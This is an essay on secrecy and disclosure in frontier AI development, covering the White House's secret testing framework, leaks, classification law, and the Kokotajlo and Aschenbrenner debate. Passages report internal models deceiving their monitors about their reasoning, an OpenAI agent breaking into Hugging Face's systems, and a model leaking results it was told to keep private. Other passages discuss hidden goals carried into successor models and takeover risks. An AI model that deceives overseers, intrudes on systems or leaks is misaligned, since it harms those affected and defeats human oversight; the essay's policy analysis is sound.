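The White House defended its secrecy partly by arguing that national security tests could contain classified information and that parts of the evaluation needed to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework to hide corruption* (2026). This is a good reason to hide the tests themselves. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. A foreign government could learn from the tests which methods of attack American officials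 feared most.

But the order already classifies the benchmark and leaves the framework unclassified. A White House official effectively conceded this by telling Axios that officials were not going to "broadcast" everything unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). An attacker would gain little from knowing who makes a decision, how long it can take or how a company can appeal.

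Export controls show that a government can publish rules and still hide its methods. De Mooy (2026) pointed out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that for decades American officials published thresholds for encryption and computing hardware while keeping their own assessments classified. A company could measure the length of its encryption keys and know whether it needed permission to export. AI has no equally good measure. The computing power used in training is easy to count, but a developer can make a model much more capable after training without using much more computing power. De Mooy therefore recommended a public threshold as a first screen, followed by classified tests.

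People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI objected to the secrecy. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually wants fewer. Thierer feared a de facto licensing system. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that secret tests can't reassure anyone, because people may suspect that a model's result depends on whether its developer has friends or enemies in the White House.

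The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised a different problem. The director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. The paper proposed that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, assess the models independently, and that the government publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. The proposal is strong because it would address both complaints without publishing the tests.

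A Semafor columnist suspected that officials had little to hide, because they did not yet know how to evaluate these models. The definitions are reportedly vague, which makes this plausible. Having little to hide is still a poor defence of the secrecy, since publishing unfinished rules would let outsiders help improve them. The government had also shown in June that, even without finished rules, it could keep the public from using a model.

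The framework's biggest gap may be models that companies never release. Nolan noted that limiting employees' access during the review would somewhat restrict internal use, which earlier proposals had often overlooked. But the review happens before a release, and officials reportedly asked companies for models that were nearly ready to launch. If a company kept its best model for itself, the order would not bring that model in for testing.

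### What changed after August

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued four federal agencies on September 1 to obtain the framework under freedom of information law. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified and that officials had already shown it to private companies. The group wanted it quickly because Congress and the California legislature were about to vote on related laws.

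The government soon produced 132 pages but had blacked out almost everything except a few officials' names, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. Even so, the Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Two Democratic senators also demanded to know how much AI companies had influenced the rules, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

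The public also lost test results from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used to publish reports on the models it examined. In June officials told it to pause the reports while they carried out the president's order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre has since added "superintelligence" to its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that White House officials had asked the centre to report to them informally, in a story carried by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

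By late 2026 Americans knew that their government was testing frontier models, but they could not read the rules or see the results. Senators, journalists and Protect Democracy could at least demand the document because this was a shallow secret, meaning that people knew it existed.

### What shortens an AI secret

Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start a company that aims to automate research with AI. California, where several leading AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. Trade secret law forbids departing researchers to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. In the bomb programmes, that kind of experience was among the hardest things for rivals to obtain.

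Spies and thieves have also obtained some secrets. Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the company's technology, though reportedly not its models. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the theft only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

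Data centres are about as hard to hide as uranium plants. The research group Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite photographs and public documents such as building permits. These estimates give outsiders a rough idea of how much training a company can do, but they don't reveal what it has trained.

Rivals can also reach the same result. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation since the late 1970s. If the companies worked independently, neither can have been far ahead in this kind of mathematics.

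The two companies may have worked independently, or researchers at one may have heard that the other had solved the problem and so learned that current models could solve it. That would be a leak of a feasibility secret, like the one at Hiroshima but on a smaller scale. Either explanation suggests that a company would struggle to keep a capability to itself for long.

### What lengthens an AI secret

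A company can slow leaks by limiting its best model to a small team that works apart from other staff. By Grimes's formula, such a team would have a very good chance of keeping the secret for years, but the formula leaves out independent discovery, which is probably the greater threat to secrecy. Frontier projects are also hard to keep small, because it takes so many people to build the data centres, prepare the data and run the training.

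AI may remove part of that difficulty. General Groves had to hire about 125,000 people and keep most of them ignorant. An AI company that hands more of its research to AI agents needs fewer people who understand the whole project, and an agent won't take a job with a competitor. But agents can also leak. OpenAI's internal model published results it had been told to keep private, which an employee in a small, carefully vetted team might not have done. People also have to monitor the agents, and in doing so they learn what the agents are working on.

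Keeping a model internal also prevents competitors from training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation that can involve millions of questions. A pause in releases may therefore slow competitors' progress as well as leave the public with older models.

Government help could make AI secrets last longer. Executive Order 14409 aims to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and intelligence agencies know far more than most companies about catching spies. But a government review also gives more people access to the secret, because officials from several agencies take part and trusted partners then use the model before the public does.

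These pressures affect some secrets more than others. A closed model's weights might never leak, since a company can store them in a few guarded places. But if a rival can train an equally good model, it doesn't need those weights, and they become much less valuable even if they stay secret. GCHQ was in a similar position when it kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for two decades after academics had published the methods.

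### Why a few months could matter

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long a lead in capability lasts, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI estimated that open models have historically trailed closed ones by 3 to 7 months, Vesti.bg reported. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind.

That estimate compares publicly available models, so it leaves out the time a developer uses a closed model internally before release. Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months, and an open model matches it 3 to 7 months after its release. The developer then has the capability 6 to 10 months before anyone can download an equivalent model. For comparison, OpenAI used one model internally for at least two months in 2026. If companies stop releasing their best models, outsiders will have no good way to measure the lag.

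Six months is short compared with how long Bletchley Park's secrets were kept, but it may be long enough to act on a secret. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after its first atomic test. Anthropic's partners found thousands of serious software flaws in roughly their first two months with Claude Mythos Preview, and an attacker who secretly had a similar model could have used many of them.

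A short lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its rival, and its secret model lets it work twice as fast. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, while its rival makes six months' worth, so the lead doubles to a year. But even if AI writes code faster, researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and for chips to become available, so the lead may grow much less than this.

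Public institutions are slow by comparison. California's reports normally arrive every three months, and a legislature can easily take a year to pass a law. By the time officials understand what a secret model can do, its developer may have used it for several months and begun training the next one. A rival eventually catches up and ends the developer's monopoly, but that doesn't give anyone a say in what the developer did before then.

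### Could the government classify AI research?

American officials can already classify some AI research. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, information can be classified only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of several listed categories, which include scientific and technological matters related to national security. The results of the National Security Agency's own tests clearly qualify, and so would a model that a company built under a secret military contract.

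Officials normally can't classify research that a company pays for and carries out itself, however dangerous it may be. The same order also forbids them to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. Lending a model to the government for 30 days probably wouldn't allow officials to classify it, because the company would still own the model and control who else could use it.

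Other laws reach some private research, but each has limits:

- The "born secret" rule covers private work on nuclear weapons. It might apply to a bomb design that an AI model produced, but not to AI research in general.
- The Invention Secrecy Act applies to patent applications, so a company can avoid it by not applying for a patent.
- Export controls can keep technology from foreigners. The Commerce Department used them against Anthropic in June, giving it 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy, which argued that nobody had used that authority to control access to a model before.

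Export controls can have much the same effect as classification, since a company can hardly publish something it must keep from every foreigner. Courts have not settled how far this power goes. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export rules on encryption source code violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before those judges reached a decision. People can't read a model's weights as they read source code, and nobody knows whether judges would treat weights as speech.

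The government could also bring frontier AI under its control by buying it, paying for its development or taking over a project. Classification would then apply as it did to the bomb. But many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, and most of them could not get a security clearance, so classifying their work could drive away some of the people it depends on.

Congress could go further and pass a law making certain AI research secret from the moment somebody does it. The law would be easier to defend if it covered narrow subjects, such as methods for stealing weights or instructions for a biological weapon, than if it covered ways of making models more capable. Judges would then have to decide whether the government can forbid people to publish ideas they worked out for themselves, a question the *Progressive* case left open in 1979.

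## Should the most capable AI be built in secret?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI researchers, disagree about secrecy less than they seem to, because they were mostly worried about different secrets. In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that American AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that they were practically handing them to China. In 2025 Kokotajlo argued that building the most powerful AI in secret would be dangerous and wrong.

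### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He set out his argument in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI he meant a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, a higher bar than Lazar and Pascal's, which was the median human.

He guessed that the public typically heard about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay, even while they used the system to build more powerful ones, because they would fear a public backlash, competitors who might race harder, and anyone able to shut them down. The secret would also be easier to keep than in earlier corporate projects if AI did much of the research.

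Kokotajlo's estimate can be checked against the case of Claude Mythos. Anthropic's staff began using the first version on February 24, 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and the company announced the model in April, five to nine weeks later. A policy specialist quoted in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* said the US government heard about it roughly a month after the staff did. That delay is shorter than Kokotajlo's range, though the capability may have existed for some time before staff could use it. The public waited more than three months for a comparable model, Fable 5.

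Kokotajlo thought a few dozen people would work on whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few people from the executive branch would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. The second group might have to choose, for example, whether the AI should side with the company or the government in a dispute. It might also have to decide whether to spend months retraining the AI so that people could monitor its reasoning, although this would make the system weaker. The group would not consult many outside experts, because any of them might leak information.

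He expected company leaders to bring in the White House early, even if their motives were bad. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already knew about it would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

Small groups miss things, and Kokotajlo thought some failures would be hard to recover from. Developers can notice and repair most faults, but a system with the wrong goals might try to hide them or prevent the repair. If it was also more capable than its developers and had wide access to their computers, one such fault could be catastrophic. He pointed out that SpaceX's new rockets blew up in tests even though its engineers have the laws of physics and detailed simulations. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will learn.

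Kokotajlo hoped that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Extra reviewers would help most if each one was unlikely to notice a given flaw. Suppose each has a 2% chance of spotting it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, with 30 reviewers, but 0.2% with 300. The real gain would be smaller, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

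Events in 2026 gave his worry some support. Daily Sabah reported that some advanced internal models had given deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face detected the intrusion several days before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible, according to a letter released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

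Kokotajlo's last step assumes that the developers succeed and the AI does exactly what they want. A tiny group would then hold unusual power, perhaps enough to take over the government. The group might also abuse that power in smaller ways. For example, leaders who had taken reckless risks might ask the AI how to avoid trial. How worrying this is depends on how much the AI can do alone. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. If the AI still needed their help, that check would remain.

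### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would set off an intense race, which somebody careless or power-hungry would win, and that the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. By 2025 he believed that the race was happening anyway and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about an American project whether or not the American public knew about it, as the Soviet Union had found out about the atomic bomb while Congress was kept unaware.

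He conceded that his proposals would let some bad actors learn some things sooner. But he thought project leaders would exaggerate this drawback, since China would already know much of what they published.

The history of the bomb is also an argument against Kokotajlo, since Stalin expanded his programme only after Hiroshima confirmed what his spies had reported. An official announcement of an AI breakthrough could have the same effect. Kokotajlo's reasoning about China also does not cover other American companies, which could learn something new from a published result because they probably spy on each other much less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos.

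### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

In Situational Awareness, a series of essays, Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies had to protect their models' weights, because anyone who stole them would have the finished model. He thought a stolen GPT-4 would not matter much. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, since a country far behind could run many copies of it and catch up.

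The other was what he called algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a company train a better model with the same computing power. He estimated that they made training about three times as efficient each year. If so, a rival shut out of four years of improvements would need about a hundred times as much computing power to keep up. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips might have tripled Chinese companies' computing costs. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with little vetting, and that researchers gossiped about them at parties. Linwei Ding got files out of Google, according to his indictment, by pasting them into a note-taking app and saving the notes as PDFs.

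Aschenbrenner believed companies could fix much of this. Trading firms keep strategies secret that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and probably only dozens of people at an AI company need the details of any one breakthrough. Keeping out a determined state would be much harder. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, with researchers working in secure rooms under constant monitoring, and he thought this would take government help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports that RAND researchers had reached a similar conclusion about protecting weights from well-resourced states.

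His argument for secrecy is partly about safety. A developer with a lead of one or two years can spend an extra six months making a dangerous system safe without falling behind, but one with a lead of one or two months can't. He accepted that strict security might slow research by about 10%, and thought this was better than working at full speed and having everything stolen.

He predicted that American companies would leak their key breakthroughs to China within one or two years, and that they could be years ahead if they kept them secret. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. That fits his prediction, but Chinese researchers could also have made the same discoveries themselves or trained their models on American models' answers. In April 2026 Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told senators about this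 kind of training, which she called "distillation attacks" (CSET (2026)). Guarding the weights does not prevent these attacks.

Aschenbrenner also worried that a terrorist could steal a model and remove its safeguards. Concern about misuse is also a reason to delay releasing a model. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers the effect over several years unclear, because defenders need experience with the models and society may cope worse with a sudden jump in capability than with several small ones. It tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. That view is hard to reconcile with the more than 10,000 serious software flaws that Anthropic's first partners found with the model, since attackers could have found many of them too.

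The main recommendation is more persuasive. A company that delays a release should also slow its development and internal use of the model. Otherwise its staff and AI agents will keep building the next system while outsiders fall further behind. If the model has hidden goals, it could pass them on to its successor before the public sees either model.

### Which secrets are in dispute

Kokotajlo wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do, and scientists to be able to study them and criticise the company's safety arguments. He did not want companies to publish their weights. Aschenbrenner's list of things to protect did not include test scores or safety arguments, so a company could satisfy much of both proposals by locking up its weights and publishing its model's capabilities. The proposals conflict mainly over algorithmic secrets, because an outsider who studies a model closely,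 or reads a detailed account of why it is safe, may learn something about how the company made it.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom separated these kinds of openness and asked how each would affect two problems: getting an AI to do what its designers intend, and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

| Kind of openness | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
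|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | A small group is less likely to take all the benefits | A closer race | Risky in the final stages, less costly early on |
| Safety methods | Outsiders can find faults and improve them | Other secrets may slip out | Good |
| Capabilities | Society can prepare and supervise | Possibly a closer race | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Competitors have less reason to fear each other | Few | Generally good |

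Bostrom worried about a closer race because it removes the option to pause. Suppose a safety method takes six months to build and test after the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with competitors just behind it would lose its lead by doing the work. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the work. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs more slowly than the unsafe one.

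This reasoning assumes that the leader is far enough ahead to take extra time for safety, and would do so. A close race does not rule out every pause. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 despite having strong competitors, although six weeks is much less than six months.

Bostrom also gave a reason for outside scrutiny, which supports Kokotajlo. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because a weak model fails obvious tests while an unsafe one may seem fine. Outsiders may therefore improve safety work more than they speed up the rest of AI development.

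A company could be open early, when it has little to lose, and become secretive later. Bostrom pointed out that its early openness would then be worthless as a promise to share the benefits. OpenAI, which he described in 2017 as having openness built into its brand, was mostly selling closed models by 2026.

### A state project or a company anyone can buy into

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of the most capable AI, by 2027 or 2028 according to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily and that Congress would pay trillions for chips and power. He did not think private chief executives should command such a technology, and he trusted American checks and balances because they had lasted more than 200 years.

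*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues for a national project, but it concedes that existing checks and balances were not designed for such concentrated power. It proposes something like the nuclear chain of command to stop any one person or group from using the technology unchecked. That is an odd model, since an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement.

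In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed leaving AGI development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. The host government would still set safety rules and could block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the company. Rival countries could own part of it, perhaps up to 20% each, which might make them less desperate to build their own AGI first. To make the promise harder to break, the company could put some of its data centres abroad, or design them to shut down unless enough countries regularly sent an approval code.

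Bostrom argued that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compared the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimated it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be about 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally and nobody else owned.

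These figures show who would get the money more than who would have a right to decide. Citizens do not have to buy their votes, but people with no savings would have a say in the company only through a government or charity that bought shares for them. Bostrom's example includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, so a small group could keep control even if millions of people invested. His proposal would improve on a national project in one respect, because foreigners affected by AGI could gain some formal influence over it.

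| Arrangement | Who would control the AI | What the public would know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret company project | Company leaders and perhaps a few White House officials | Very little until somebody announced or leaked it |
| State-run project | The president and officials, with money from Congress | That it existed and roughly what it cost, but few technical details |
| Open global investment | Directors answerable to shareholders, under government rules | Whatever the company had to tell investors and regulators |

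An AI company could be openly owned and still tell the public little. Companies listed on an American stock exchange have to disclose a lot about their business, which Bostrom gave as one reason AI companies might prefer to stay private. He suggested that regulators could waive some disclosure requirements, or that a company could minimise them by listing its shares in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands. Either step could make the project easier to start but would remove one of the public's few ways of learning about it.

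### Partial disclosure, item by item

Kokotajlo proposed that companies publish their best internal test results once their models reached certain scores. A rival would learn that those scores were possible and how far behind it was, but not how to reach them. The public would have time to prepare, and legislators would know when to ask questions. By late 2026 companies published such results when it suited them. In September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November it released figures on its progress in pretraining, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). California requires large developers to publish a risk report before they release a new frontier model, but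 their staff can use the model before the report is published.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate. Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish one, keep it up to date and invite criticism. The public could then check the reasoning instead of relying on a company's assurance. Publishing a safety case would do little to help a rival build a better model. But a full description of the company's monitoring could help an attacker evade it, so the company would have to omit some details. California's and New York's laws do not require a safety case for each internal model. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would go further than those laws by making larger developers publish a risk assessment of their internal use every three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

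Giving outside researchers access is riskier. Kokotajlo suggested letting at least 10,000 of them use every model that a company was using internally, under heavy monitoring. The public would get evidence from people the company did not employ, but a rival could recruit some of the researchers and train its own model on the answers they collected. A limit on questions would make this harder. If each researcher could ask 1,000 questions, the rival would need 1,000 researchers to collect a million answers. The limit would also prevent some useful safety research.

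None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires this kind of access. Anthropic's early partners could use Mythos Preview, but mainly to find flaws in their own software, not in the model. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* described another option under discussion, in which companies would offer business and scientific applications instead of a model's full abilities. That would share some of the benefits, but outsiders would learn much less about what the model could do.

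Employees can report concerns to a regulator without revealing anything to a rival, and protecting those who do gives the public some assurance that a company can't simply hide a danger its staff have noticed. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Kokotajlo thought companies should also encourage their staff to criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. This would inform more people but make it easier to reveal a technical secret by accident. Public criticism would matter most if the officials who received private complaints were already part of the project.

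Securing a model's weights keeps the finished model from rivals and protects the public from thieves who would remove its safeguards. Outsiders can still study the model through a connection the company controls, but they can't take it apart as they could with a downloaded copy. Companies already try to keep the weights of closed models secret, and California requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased ones. Those explanations do not show that the protections would stop a foreign intelligence agency. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind rated its own security in 2024 at level 0 on a scale that ran to 4.

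### Publishing nearly everything except the weights

By July 2026 the AI Futures Project favoured much more disclosure. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, part of its proposal for a deal between the United States and China, would make nearly all AI research public, including code and algorithms. Model weights and some training data would stay in secure data centres. Data could leave these centres at only about one megabyte a second, and everything that left would be published. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days, even with no other traffic on the connection.

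The plan's first argument is that secret research forces officials who regulate a company to rely for technical advice on its employees, who have an interest in the answer. *total research transparency would be nice* adds that if research were public, researchers at competing companies would have the knowledge and motive to point out violations. Published training records would also make it much harder for a developer to train a model to be secretly loyal to it. And companies would gain little by racing to make discoveries that all their competitors could read.

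The plan gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Nearly all research is public | 67% |
| Researchers work in a secure area, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% |
| Researchers may not leave the secure area or send information out | 14% |

If these guesses are right, ordinary secrecy would protect only another fifth of the progress, while serious protection would mean confining the researchers. But the people who made the estimates say they are not security experts, so their numbers are weak evidence.

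Total transparency also depends on the rest of the plan, under which the United States and China would both limit the development of new algorithms, leaving fewer dangerous ones to leak. A single American company that published everything in 2026, without any agreement to slow down, would have given its competitors what Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. Another problem, acknowledged in the plan, is that companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them if they had to publish the results. This applies to milder forms of disclosure too.

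### Would disclosure matter without the power to stop a project?

A company could publish its test results and safety case, read the criticism and carry on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem about a proposed federal framework. Government evaluators would have to examine a model before its release, but they could not block it, and the company could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. Kokotajlo accepted that under his own proposals "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the decisions.

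Disclosure can still help people use powers they already have. Legislators can pass a law, customers can leave, and employees can refuse to work on a project. But these actions take time and may fail. Congressman Engel's threats in 1945 got him a tour of Oak Ridge but no say in the atomic bomb project.

Letting officials stop a project without explaining why is also dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 without publicly explaining the security problem, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had prevented a disaster or overreacted. A group of senators later wrote that the government's actions had raised "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026).

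The AI Futures Project came to want binding limits as well as disclosure. In August 2026 its *How to pace the US frontier* suggested, among other options, requiring companies to use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, which would reverse the gap that worried Kokotajlo. Another option was to require companies to devote about a quarter of their computing power to safety research and publish the results.

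The most ambitious option would give outside assessors the same access as employees and let the government enforce a limit on risk. The proposal's example is a limit of 1% a month for each company on the risk of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%. The proposal describes this level of risk as enormously high by the standards of aviation, but says that even 1% might be hard to achieve.

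Such assessments involve a lot of judgement, so a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A fixed rule about the age of models would be harder to abuse, but it would also restrict a company that had good evidence its newest model was safe. If the government does rely on judgement, publishing the assessors' reasons would help courts and legislators challenge them.

OpenAI has accepted part of this in principle. Its *a blueprint for a federal framework* states that no single company should decide the pace of AI development and that democratic governments should set the rules. But Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Without such audits, a government with the power to stop a project would depend largely on the developer to tell it when to do so.
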